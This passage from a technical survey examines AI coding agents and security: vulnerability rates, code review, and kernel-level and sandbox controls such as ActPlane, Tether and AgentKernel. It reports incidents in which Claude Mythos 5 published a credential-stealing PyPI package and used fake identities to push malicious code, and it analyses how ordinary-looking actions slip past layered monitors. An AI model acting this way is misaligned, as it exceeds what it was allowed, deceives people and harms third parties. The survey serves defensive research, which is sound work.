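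Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, assume that a reviewer can't infer the code author's intent. Their reviewer therefore treats everything the code author controls as untrusted, including comments, documentation and tests, and checks any claim in them against the code. For the invoice service, the reviewer would ask whether anything still stops one customer from reading another's invoices. This question catches the mistake and the sabotage equally well. But if the gateway's code is in a different repository, a reviewer who can read only the billing code would also block the requested simplification, which is harmless.

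### How often agents write vulnerable code

Wu and colleagues built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task removed the code where a vulnerability had been and described what the replacement should do, without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the highest share of tasks with code that was both working and secure was only 25.1%, by Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6-Sol's code worked in 89.1% of tasks and was also secure in 24.7%, so about 72% of its working solutions failed the security tests.

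The agents did better when protection was part of careful programming, such as checking that data fits into memory, than when it depended on a policy that nobody had stated. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks were working and secure, compared with 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for tasks about which information to withhold. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6-Sol's overall figure substantially, to 46.2%, with little effect on whether the code worked, but more than half of the tasks still failed.

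These rates don't apply to ordinary commits, because every task came from a place where human programmers had already made mistakes. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports a lower rate from a survey of existing code. Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI tools and found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the Python files, the highest rate of any language in the survey. The true rate may be higher, since the count excludes any weaknesses the detection tools missed. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven older models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 48.4% to 62.4% of the results. The rate depends so much on the choice of tasks that no single percentage describes "AI-written code".

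### How often people and static analysis find the flaws

Recent evidence on human reviewers comes mostly from small studies of developers checking code they have just produced. In the 14 coding sessions reported in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two developers caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One immediately noticed a missing access check much like the one in the invoice example. The AI's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could have changed anyone else's profile. The other found a problem by asking the AI whether there were any.

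Knowing that their code will be checked for security doesn't seem to be enough to make developers write secure code. Participants in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) knew this, yet none wrote fully secure code, with or without AI help, and most were confident that they had. A separate reviewer might do better, but the evidence is less direct. *SeRe* (2026) cites an earlier finding that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source browser project, addressed security. This suggests that reviewers pay little attention to security, but it doesn't show how many flaws they missed.

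Static analysis tools search code for known dangerous patterns without running it. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared two of them, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human labels on AI-written code samples, 39% of which were vulnerable. Semgrep agreed with the labels on 65% of samples and CodeQL on 61%. Marking every sample secure would also have matched the labels 61% of the time.

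The same study reports the share of samples that each tool classified as secure, so we can calculate the tools' error rates. CodeQL missed about 74% of the vulnerable samples and flagged about 16% of the secure ones. Semgrep missed about 44% and flagged about 30%. Some of these false alarms may have been correct, because the human labels covered only one kind of weakness per sample. Using several tools together finds more flaws but gives reviewers more warnings to check. In another study that *SeRe* cites, 76% of the warnings from a combination of tools were irrelevant.

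A missing access check is especially hard for these tools to detect, because whether a program needs one depends on what the program is for. Chen and colleagues ran CodeQL on 21 harmful pull requests that its rules applied to. It identified none of the vulnerabilities, and the one alert it raised was about something else.

### How often AI reviewers find them

*GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) tested GitHub's AI reviewer on seven sets of deliberately vulnerable code with hundreds of known flaws. The reviewer made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling and style, although AI reviewers have improved quickly.

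Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested newer reviewers on 1,800 real changes that had introduced bugs of all kinds. On the 1,000 changes from open-source projects, the best reviewer found 47.7% of bugs in February 2026 and 71.9% in July. The July model found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, but 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The lower figure is more useful to a team that already has human reviewers. Results were up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. The benchmark counts a bug as found if it appears among the reviewer's five most serious comments, and doesn't count false alarms.

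*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), a study at Airbnb, tested LLM reviewers on 40 pull requests that had introduced confirmed vulnerabilities into the company's software. The best model, GPT-5.5, found 57% of them (95% confidence interval 42% to 72%). This may slightly overstate its ability, because the researchers had improved the reviewer's instructions by studying its failures, which can tailor the instructions to the test. They also left out vulnerabilities that took several pull requests to introduce.

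Chen and colleagues also included harmless changes, so they could measure false alarms. They compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with PRGuard, which they built and ran with two models.

| Reviewer | Harmful changes blocked | Actual flaw identified | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 24 of 31 | 16 of 31 | 0 of 6 |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek, same changes | 22 of 31 | 22 of 31 | 0 of 6 |
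| PRGuard with DeepSeek, larger set | 49 of 63 | 52 of 63 | 4 of 50 |
| PRGuard with GPT-5.5, larger set | 43 of 63 | 54 of 63 | 5 of 50 |

CodeRabbit blocked slightly more of the 31 harmful changes than PRGuard, but often for the wrong reason. A developer who fixes the problem CodeRabbit reports may then merge the real vulnerability. The comparison somewhat favours PRGuard, because an earlier run of PRGuard found 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities.

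PRGuard with DeepSeek blocked 8% of harmless changes. At that rate, a team that proposes 500 harmless changes a week would have to investigate about 40 of them. The rate for everyday work is probably lower, because the harmless changes in the test were all repairs to security-sensitive code.

The larger set contains 37 changes that removed an existing protection, as the invoice commit does. PRGuard identified all 37 flaws with either model, but blocked only 33 of the changes with DeepSeek and 26 with GPT-5.5. The detection rate is encouraging, but each of these changes only reversed a small security fix, whereas the invoice commit surrounds the deletion with routine edits. Yang and colleagues found that reviewers do worse on large, mixed changes.

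A check that was never written is harder to spot than one that was deleted, because no changed line shows the omission. CodeRabbit blocked 9 of 14 changes of this kind but identified the real flaw in only 3. It also identified none of the 7 flaws whose evidence was outside the edited files, compared with 16 of the other 24.

### Code that runs on strangers' machines

Harmful code can spread far beyond the company that accepts it. In 2024, an attacker placed a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools, and it reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee et al., 2026) recounts that the attacker had made honest contributions for years. The attacker hid part of the attack in test files and put the script that activated it only in the release archives. An engineer found the backdoor by chance while investigating slow logins. In the paper's tests, AI reviewers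 caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 planted flaws.

Anyone can publish a new package on a package registry, so an agent can distribute harmful code there without first winning a project's trust. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the Python registry PyPI during a hacking exercise against a fictional company. The company's instructions for new developers mentioned a package that didn't exist. Claude published one under that name, expecting the company's systems to install it.

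The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials back to Claude, which used them to enter more of the company's systems. Claude hadn't known that the company existed when uploading the package.

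Unintended internet access made this possible. Anthropic had told Claude that the exercise had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the test, had left it connected. Claude didn't break out of a sandbox to reach PyPI, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point. In July, Anthropic considered the incident closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later assessment, it also blamed the model, which had explained away good evidence that the systems were real. When researchers edited the record to make that evidence clearer, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

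In a separate incident that July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents internet access for a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted a pull request containing malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual network traffic and only then found the pull request. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI found no resulting harm, but warns that this outcome depended on people being vigilant and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

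### Safeguards between a commit and its users

Tests protect best when someone other than the agent writes them and the agent can't edit them. The invoice service needs a test that logs in as one customer, requests another customer's invoice and checks that the service refuses. An agent that overlooks this case in its code will probably overlook it in its own tests. In Wu and colleagues' study, the model Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks for its replacement of a file-import service. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Independent tests also have gaps, because they cover only the cases someone thought of. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) makes the same point about patches, which can pass every test and still leave the vulnerability in place.

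Required review works better on small changes. A team can tell its agents to keep clean-ups separate from changes in behaviour, so that reviewers don't miss a deleted check among renamed variables. It can also use a different model to review the code. When Wu and colleagues tested six agents, the best one solved 25.1% of the tasks securely, but 44.0% were solved securely by at least one agent, which suggests that models make different security mistakes. However, the tasks tested writing code rather than reviewing it, and none of the six agents solved the other 56% securely.

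Restricted build credentials stop an agent from bypassing review. The agent can propose code, but only a build service can publish it, and only from the reviewed main version. The part of the service that runs tests should not hold the publishing credential, because the agent may have written those tests. These controls don't stop the invoice commit, because it passes through every approved step.

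Companies that install other people's packages can apply similar limits. If the security company's scanner had held no useful credentials, Claude's code could not have stolen any. A company that waited a day before installing new packages would have avoided this package, though it would also get urgent security fixes a day late.

Signed provenance is a signed record of the source code and build system that produced a program. It lets users detect a file that someone has replaced or built from different code. With xz, a requirement to build releases only from the public repository could have exposed the extra script in the archives. But provenance doesn't show that a program is safe. The flawed invoice program would have a valid record, and a signature on the PyPI package would have confirmed only who had uploaded it.

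In a gradual release, a company gives a new version to a few customers first and withdraws it if something goes wrong. This works well for crashes, which show up quickly in error logs. The missing ownership check causes no errors, because every improper request succeeds. Starting with a few customers also doesn't limit the exposure to their data. If 100 of the company's 10,000 customers get the new version, each of them can read the invoices of all 10,000. Withdrawing the version prevents further access, but the company can't take back the invoices people have already read.

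## Joining the layers and choosing which one to rely on

The tracing tool *AgentSight* matches an agent's reasoning with a record of what its programs did. Several research systems from 2026 go further and turn a statement of what the agent should do into checks on what its programs do to the machine.

### From a written instruction to a kernel check

Many software projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, with rules such as "run the tests before committing". In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected these files from 64 popular projects and found 1,361 rules about behaviour. A computer could check 83% of them against files, commands or connections, but about three-quarters of these checkable rules left out a detail the check would need, such as which command runs the project's tests.

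ActPlane has the agent fill in the missing part, because the agent has usually already read the project. In a project written in Go, the agent might write a rule that blocks any `git commit` unless `go test` has succeeded since the last change to a Go file. A compiler turns the rule into a table for a small program in the kernel, the core of the operating system. That program checks the table whenever a process starts another program, uses a file or opens a connection, and it blocks any commit that would break the rule.

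The rule covers every process the agent starts, including a script the agent wrote earlier that contains a commit. A check on tool calls might read only the script's name and miss the commit. ActPlane also attaches labels to data. A process that reads a password file takes on the file's label, and a rule can stop any process with that label from connecting to an outside host.

When the agent breaks a rule, ActPlane can block the operation, kill the process or only notify the agent. It also returns the reason, so the agent learns that it has to run the tests first.

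An agent could write weak rules for itself, so ActPlane locks any rules loaded before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions later, but the kernel rejects changes that would loosen the earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues claim security only for the locked rules. The agent's own rules help an agent that means well but makes mistakes.

Protection that depends on loading order fails if something else loads first. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before it asked the user whether to trust the folder. An attacker could put a command in those settings that would run on the developer's machine before the question appeared. Anthropic fixed this by not reading the settings until the user agrees.

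### Trying a command before it counts

Running a command is the surest way to find out what it does, but doing so may cause damage. So *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable sandbox first.

1. The command can read the machine's real files, but any changes it makes go into a temporary layer on top of them.
2. A tracing tool records the command's system calls, and a proxy holds each outgoing request.
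3. Tether translates this record into 11 kinds of action, such as copying one file to another or uploading a file to a host.
4. A policy checks the actions. If they comply, Tether applies the changes to the real files and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Suppose a company's server list is confidential, and an agent is allowed to upload status reports to GitHub. The agent uploads a report, copies the server list over it, and runs the same upload command again. Both commands have the same text and go to the same host, so a rule based on the text or the host has to treat them alike. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the list also passed its confidential label to the report.

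System calls don't show exactly which data went where, so when a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether conservatively treats the second as a copy of the first.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties that hold for any sequence of actions, however long, including that data labelled secret never leaves the local network. The proofs take the translated actions as given, so they don't show that the translation is correct. When the researchers had an AI agent attack Tether, 40% of attacks succeeded at first. Some of the flaws were in the tracing, which had missed hard links (extra names for the same file). After they fixed the flaws, none of the attacks succeeded, but the test had only ten tasks.

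### Two variants

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every agent will eventually turn malicious. Its design starts with a formal policy for files, processes and connections. A logic solver checks this policy against general principles, for instance that a downloaded script never has more rights than the agent that runs it. A compiler then translates the policy into rules on system calls, and a monitor outside the agent enforces them. One rule bans outgoing connections after the agent has read a sensitive file, much as Schneider's two-state monitor does. Another lets the agent refer to a password without reading it.

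In *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), fixed rules check each tool call, and a model judges whether ambiguous or high-impact calls fit the user's goal. Together they produce a list of the files and hosts that this one call may use. The kernel restricts the tool, and every process it starts, to that list. Afterwards, AgentKernel compares the record with the agent's stated plan, which can expose steps that the agent claims to have taken but didn't.

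### What the tests found

| Test | Tasks | Harmful cases stopped | Harmless cases affected | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane, project rules | 190 short coding episodes | 86 of 114 | 18 of 76 blocked | 1.9% on replayed agent work; up to 8.4% on a heavy build |
| ActPlane, safety | 361 office and assistant tasks | 78 of 106 | A rule fired in 16% of tasks that were safe without it | Not measured separately |
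| Tether | 1,934 recorded runs by coding agents | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 blocked | No figure, but tracing slowed the experiments |
| ClawLess | None | – | – | – |
| AgentKernel | None yet | – | – | – |

In the test on project rules, ActPlane did better than three checks on tool calls, which stopped 38 to 44 of the 114 violations and blocked 24 to 28 of the 76 harmless episodes. But two-thirds of the violations used scripts or other indirect routes by design, so ActPlane's lead would be smaller where agents mostly act directly. Nearly all of ActPlane's false blocks came from rules that the model had written too broadly.

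The explanations mattered as much as the kernel. Without them, ActPlane detected almost as many violations, but the agent then complied in only 27 cases instead of 86. False blocks also fell without the explanations, from 18 to 1. An agent that gets a clear explanation probably obeys mistaken rules too.

Tether's perfect score covers only runs it can model, which excludes those with background processes or databases. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks. The result is good evidence that Tether reliably enforces a suitable policy, but a company with a new policy should expect more false blocks at first. Some false blocks are hard to avoid. If an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search opens every secret file, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

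On the same runs, Claude Code's auto mode missed 29 of the 344 attacks and blocked 155 of the 1,590 harmless runs. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy in writing, it blocked 55 harmless runs, fewer than Tether did, but missed 37 attacks. In both settings, it failed to detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

### Once an action reaches a remote service

Kernel checks cover only the machine they run on. Of the 28 unsafe tasks that ActPlane failed to stop, some involved an upload or a database change inside another service. Others involved harmful text in a message or a file, which ActPlane doesn't inspect.

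In the staging example, the kernel can record that the storage provider's program was run with the argument "delete" and connected to the provider, but not what the volume contained or who needed it. Tether's proxy could hold the request, but the prototype decrypts web traffic only for the simulated services in its tests. Once the proxy forwards a deletion, discarding the sandbox doesn't restore the volume.

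At PocketOS, a local rule might have helped earlier. If someone had labelled the token's file as secret, Tether's policy would have blocked the agent from reading it. But Crane had created the token only to manage web domains, so he might not have thought the file needed a label.

No rule of this kind would have stopped the invoice commit, because the agent edited a file it was supposed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a model to inspect the content.

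### Isolation also hides the agent from defenders

Companies often install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to look for suspicious programs and file changes. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to businesses, the businesses' security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The software could detect Cowork's virtual machine only as a single opaque process, which is the semantic gap in its original sense.

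As a partial remedy, administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, though Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Administrators can use the logs to find out how files were deleted, but not to stop the deletion.

A company could run detection software inside the virtual machine instead, but an agent that gained full control there could switch it off. Of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms, only two are outside the virtual machine's operating system and would survive such a takeover. It therefore makes sense to put the detailed tracing inside the virtual machine and the most important limits outside it.

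Reliability also affects where each part should run. Anthropic later moved Cowork's main loop out of the virtual machine, because the whole product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The code that Claude runs stayed inside. Anthropic also moved out the tool servers on the user's computer, partly because they had been harder to audit inside the virtual machine.

### When two layers miss the same action

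Suppose a set of fixed rules misses 40% of harmful actions, a figure assumed for illustration, and a monitor misses 17%, as auto mode did with overeager actions. An action gets through only if both miss it. If their failures are independent, the joint miss rate is

0.40 × 0.17 = 0.068, or 6.8%.

Independence means the monitor does as well on the actions the rules miss as on the others. If the rules miss everything the monitor misses, the joint miss rate is 17%, and the rules add no protection. The rate can't be higher, because the monitor catches the other 83%.

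Some harmful actions are more obvious than others, which pushes the joint rate towards 17%. Suppose 80 of 100 harmful actions are blatant, 20 look ordinary, and the two layers fail independently within each group.

| Harmful actions | Number | Missed by rules | Missed by monitor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 80 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary-looking | 20 | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 17 | 14 |

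Each layer has the same miss rate as before, but together they now miss 14%, about twice what they would miss if their failures were independent. An attacker who knows this will choose actions that look ordinary, and the two layers together miss 65% of those.

Ordinary-looking actions cause this overlap because each layer relies on some departure from normal work, such as an unlisted host, a missing permission or an unrequested step. The Cowork upload went to a permitted host, and Anthropic writes that the model layer had nothing anomalous to catch either.

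In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the failures of the testers and the automatic monitor overlapped slightly. Both missed the same 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their failures had been independent.

The overlap was much stronger among the three checks that Zheng and colleagues compared with ActPlane. One used a model, one matched text patterns and one tracked information flow. All three read the same tool call, so they caught almost none of the violations hidden behind a harmless-looking command. ActPlane caught more because it observed what the command did. A second layer therefore helps most when it uses evidence that the first one lacks.

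Layers can also pass errors to each other. AgentKernel's checks share labels that record where data came from and how far to trust it. If the first check misidentifies the sender of a message, the later ones start from the wrong level of trust. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and have each check retest earlier claims before relying on them.

If either layer can block an action, a false alarm from either one blocks a harmless run. In the Tether tests, Tether blocked 4.7% of harmless runs and auto mode blocked 9.7%. Using both would have blocked between 9.7% and 14.4%, depending on how often they blocked the same runs. Adding auto mode would not have stopped any more attacks, because Tether stopped all the attacks in those tests.

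### Can a model be the gatekeeper?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against trusting either the agent's own model or a second model used as a gatekeeper. Engineers can specify which requests a conventional reference monitor should allow, given earlier events, and check its code against that specification. A model that judges actions has no such specification. Its miss rate on past tests doesn't guarantee how it will handle the next input, which an attacker may have written.

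The paper's complaint is that a model used as a monitor is probabilistic and has no bound on its chance of failure comparable to encryption's. Encryption can fail too, but its designers can relate the chance of failure to a mathematical problem they have good reason to think is hard. In the Tether tests, auto mode sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

Supporters of model-based gatekeepers can reply that only a model can interpret context. Zou and colleagues point out that a file write looks the same to the kernel whether sound reasoning or a poisoned memory led to it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues, however, that natural language is too ambiguous for permission to depend on a model's reading of it, so an explicit policy should set the limits separately. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to ensure the policy captures what people meant.

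This answer moves the interpretation to an earlier stage but doesn't remove it. In ActPlane, a model still has to read the instruction and write the rule, and it sometimes writes the rule too broadly. Interpreting the instruction earlier is still useful because a person can inspect the rule before the agent starts, and an attacker's web page can't loosen it later.

Fixed rules can also make agents less useful, as CaMeL's low completion rates showed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts this loss of usefulness and proposes controlled exceptions. Results from newer systems suggest the loss can be smaller. Tether blocked fewer harmless runs than auto mode did with its default settings. On 21 coding tasks, ActPlane raised the score for carrying out the user's specific requests by 9.9 points. But the test conditions favoured both systems, because Tether's policy had been tuned on the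 benchmarks and each of the 21 tasks contained a rule that ActPlane could enforce.

A capable agent might also break out of whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites the cryptographer Matthew Green for this objection and responds that the Hugging Face incident exposed specific gaps in the boundary, not a failure of containment in general.

Lu and colleagues face the same difficulty. They assume that agents can attack any security mechanism, but that their own monitor has no vulnerabilities. They admit that no such software exists, so in practice they try to trust as little code as possible. They count one publicly catalogued vulnerability in ten years for software kernels such as gVisor, which stand between a program and the real kernel, and 37 for Docker. The comparison is rough, because researchers may have examined Docker more closely.

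Anthropic reports that the established isolation tools in its products held, and that the flaws were in components it had built around them. This is a good reason to prefer well-tested tools. It is weaker evidence that those tools will hold against future agents, which may find flaws that earlier attackers missed, as OpenAI's agents did in the package service.

The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is content for models to plan and to judge meaning, as long as an independent mechanism authorises each protected action. In practice, the crucial question is whether a model can only refuse actions or can also grant exceptions. AgentKernel takes the first approach and combines permissions by intersection:

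permitted = developer's limit ∩ operator's limit ∩ limit for this task.

If the developer allows a tool to read and write but the operator allows only reading, the tool can only read, whatever a model decides about the task. If the model judges the task wrongly, the agent can misuse the permissions it already has but can't gain new ones.

Claude Code is more flexible than Cowork's original design. A process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic warns that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click could get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. In Cowork's original design, no component had the authority to make such an exception.

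### Hard limits first

Anthropic advises setting limits on the agent's environment first and then using models to steer what it does within them. It bases this advice on the phishing exercise and the Cowork leak. It also adjusts the limits to the user. Claude Code can ask for approval before running a shell command because a developer can often judge the command, but most Cowork users can't, so Cowork needs a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval.

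In Cowork, Claude can reach only the folders that the user shares. A folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last setting stops Claude from deleting files, but Claude could still replace the correct figures in a report with wrong ones. Only a model or a person who understands the report could notice the error.

Some tasks allow few hard limits. For example, an agent that maintains a live service needs permission to change it. Anthropic says the model layer has to compensate when limits on the environment aren't available. It describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

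For the staging agent, the hard limits would be a token that works only on the staging account and a provider that keeps deleted volumes for thirty days. These limits don't check whether the agent has chosen the right volume, so a monitor does that and refers uncertain cases to the developer. If the monitor misses one wrong deletion in six, each miss leaves the colleague without a test database until someone restores it, but the agent can't reach the customers' data.
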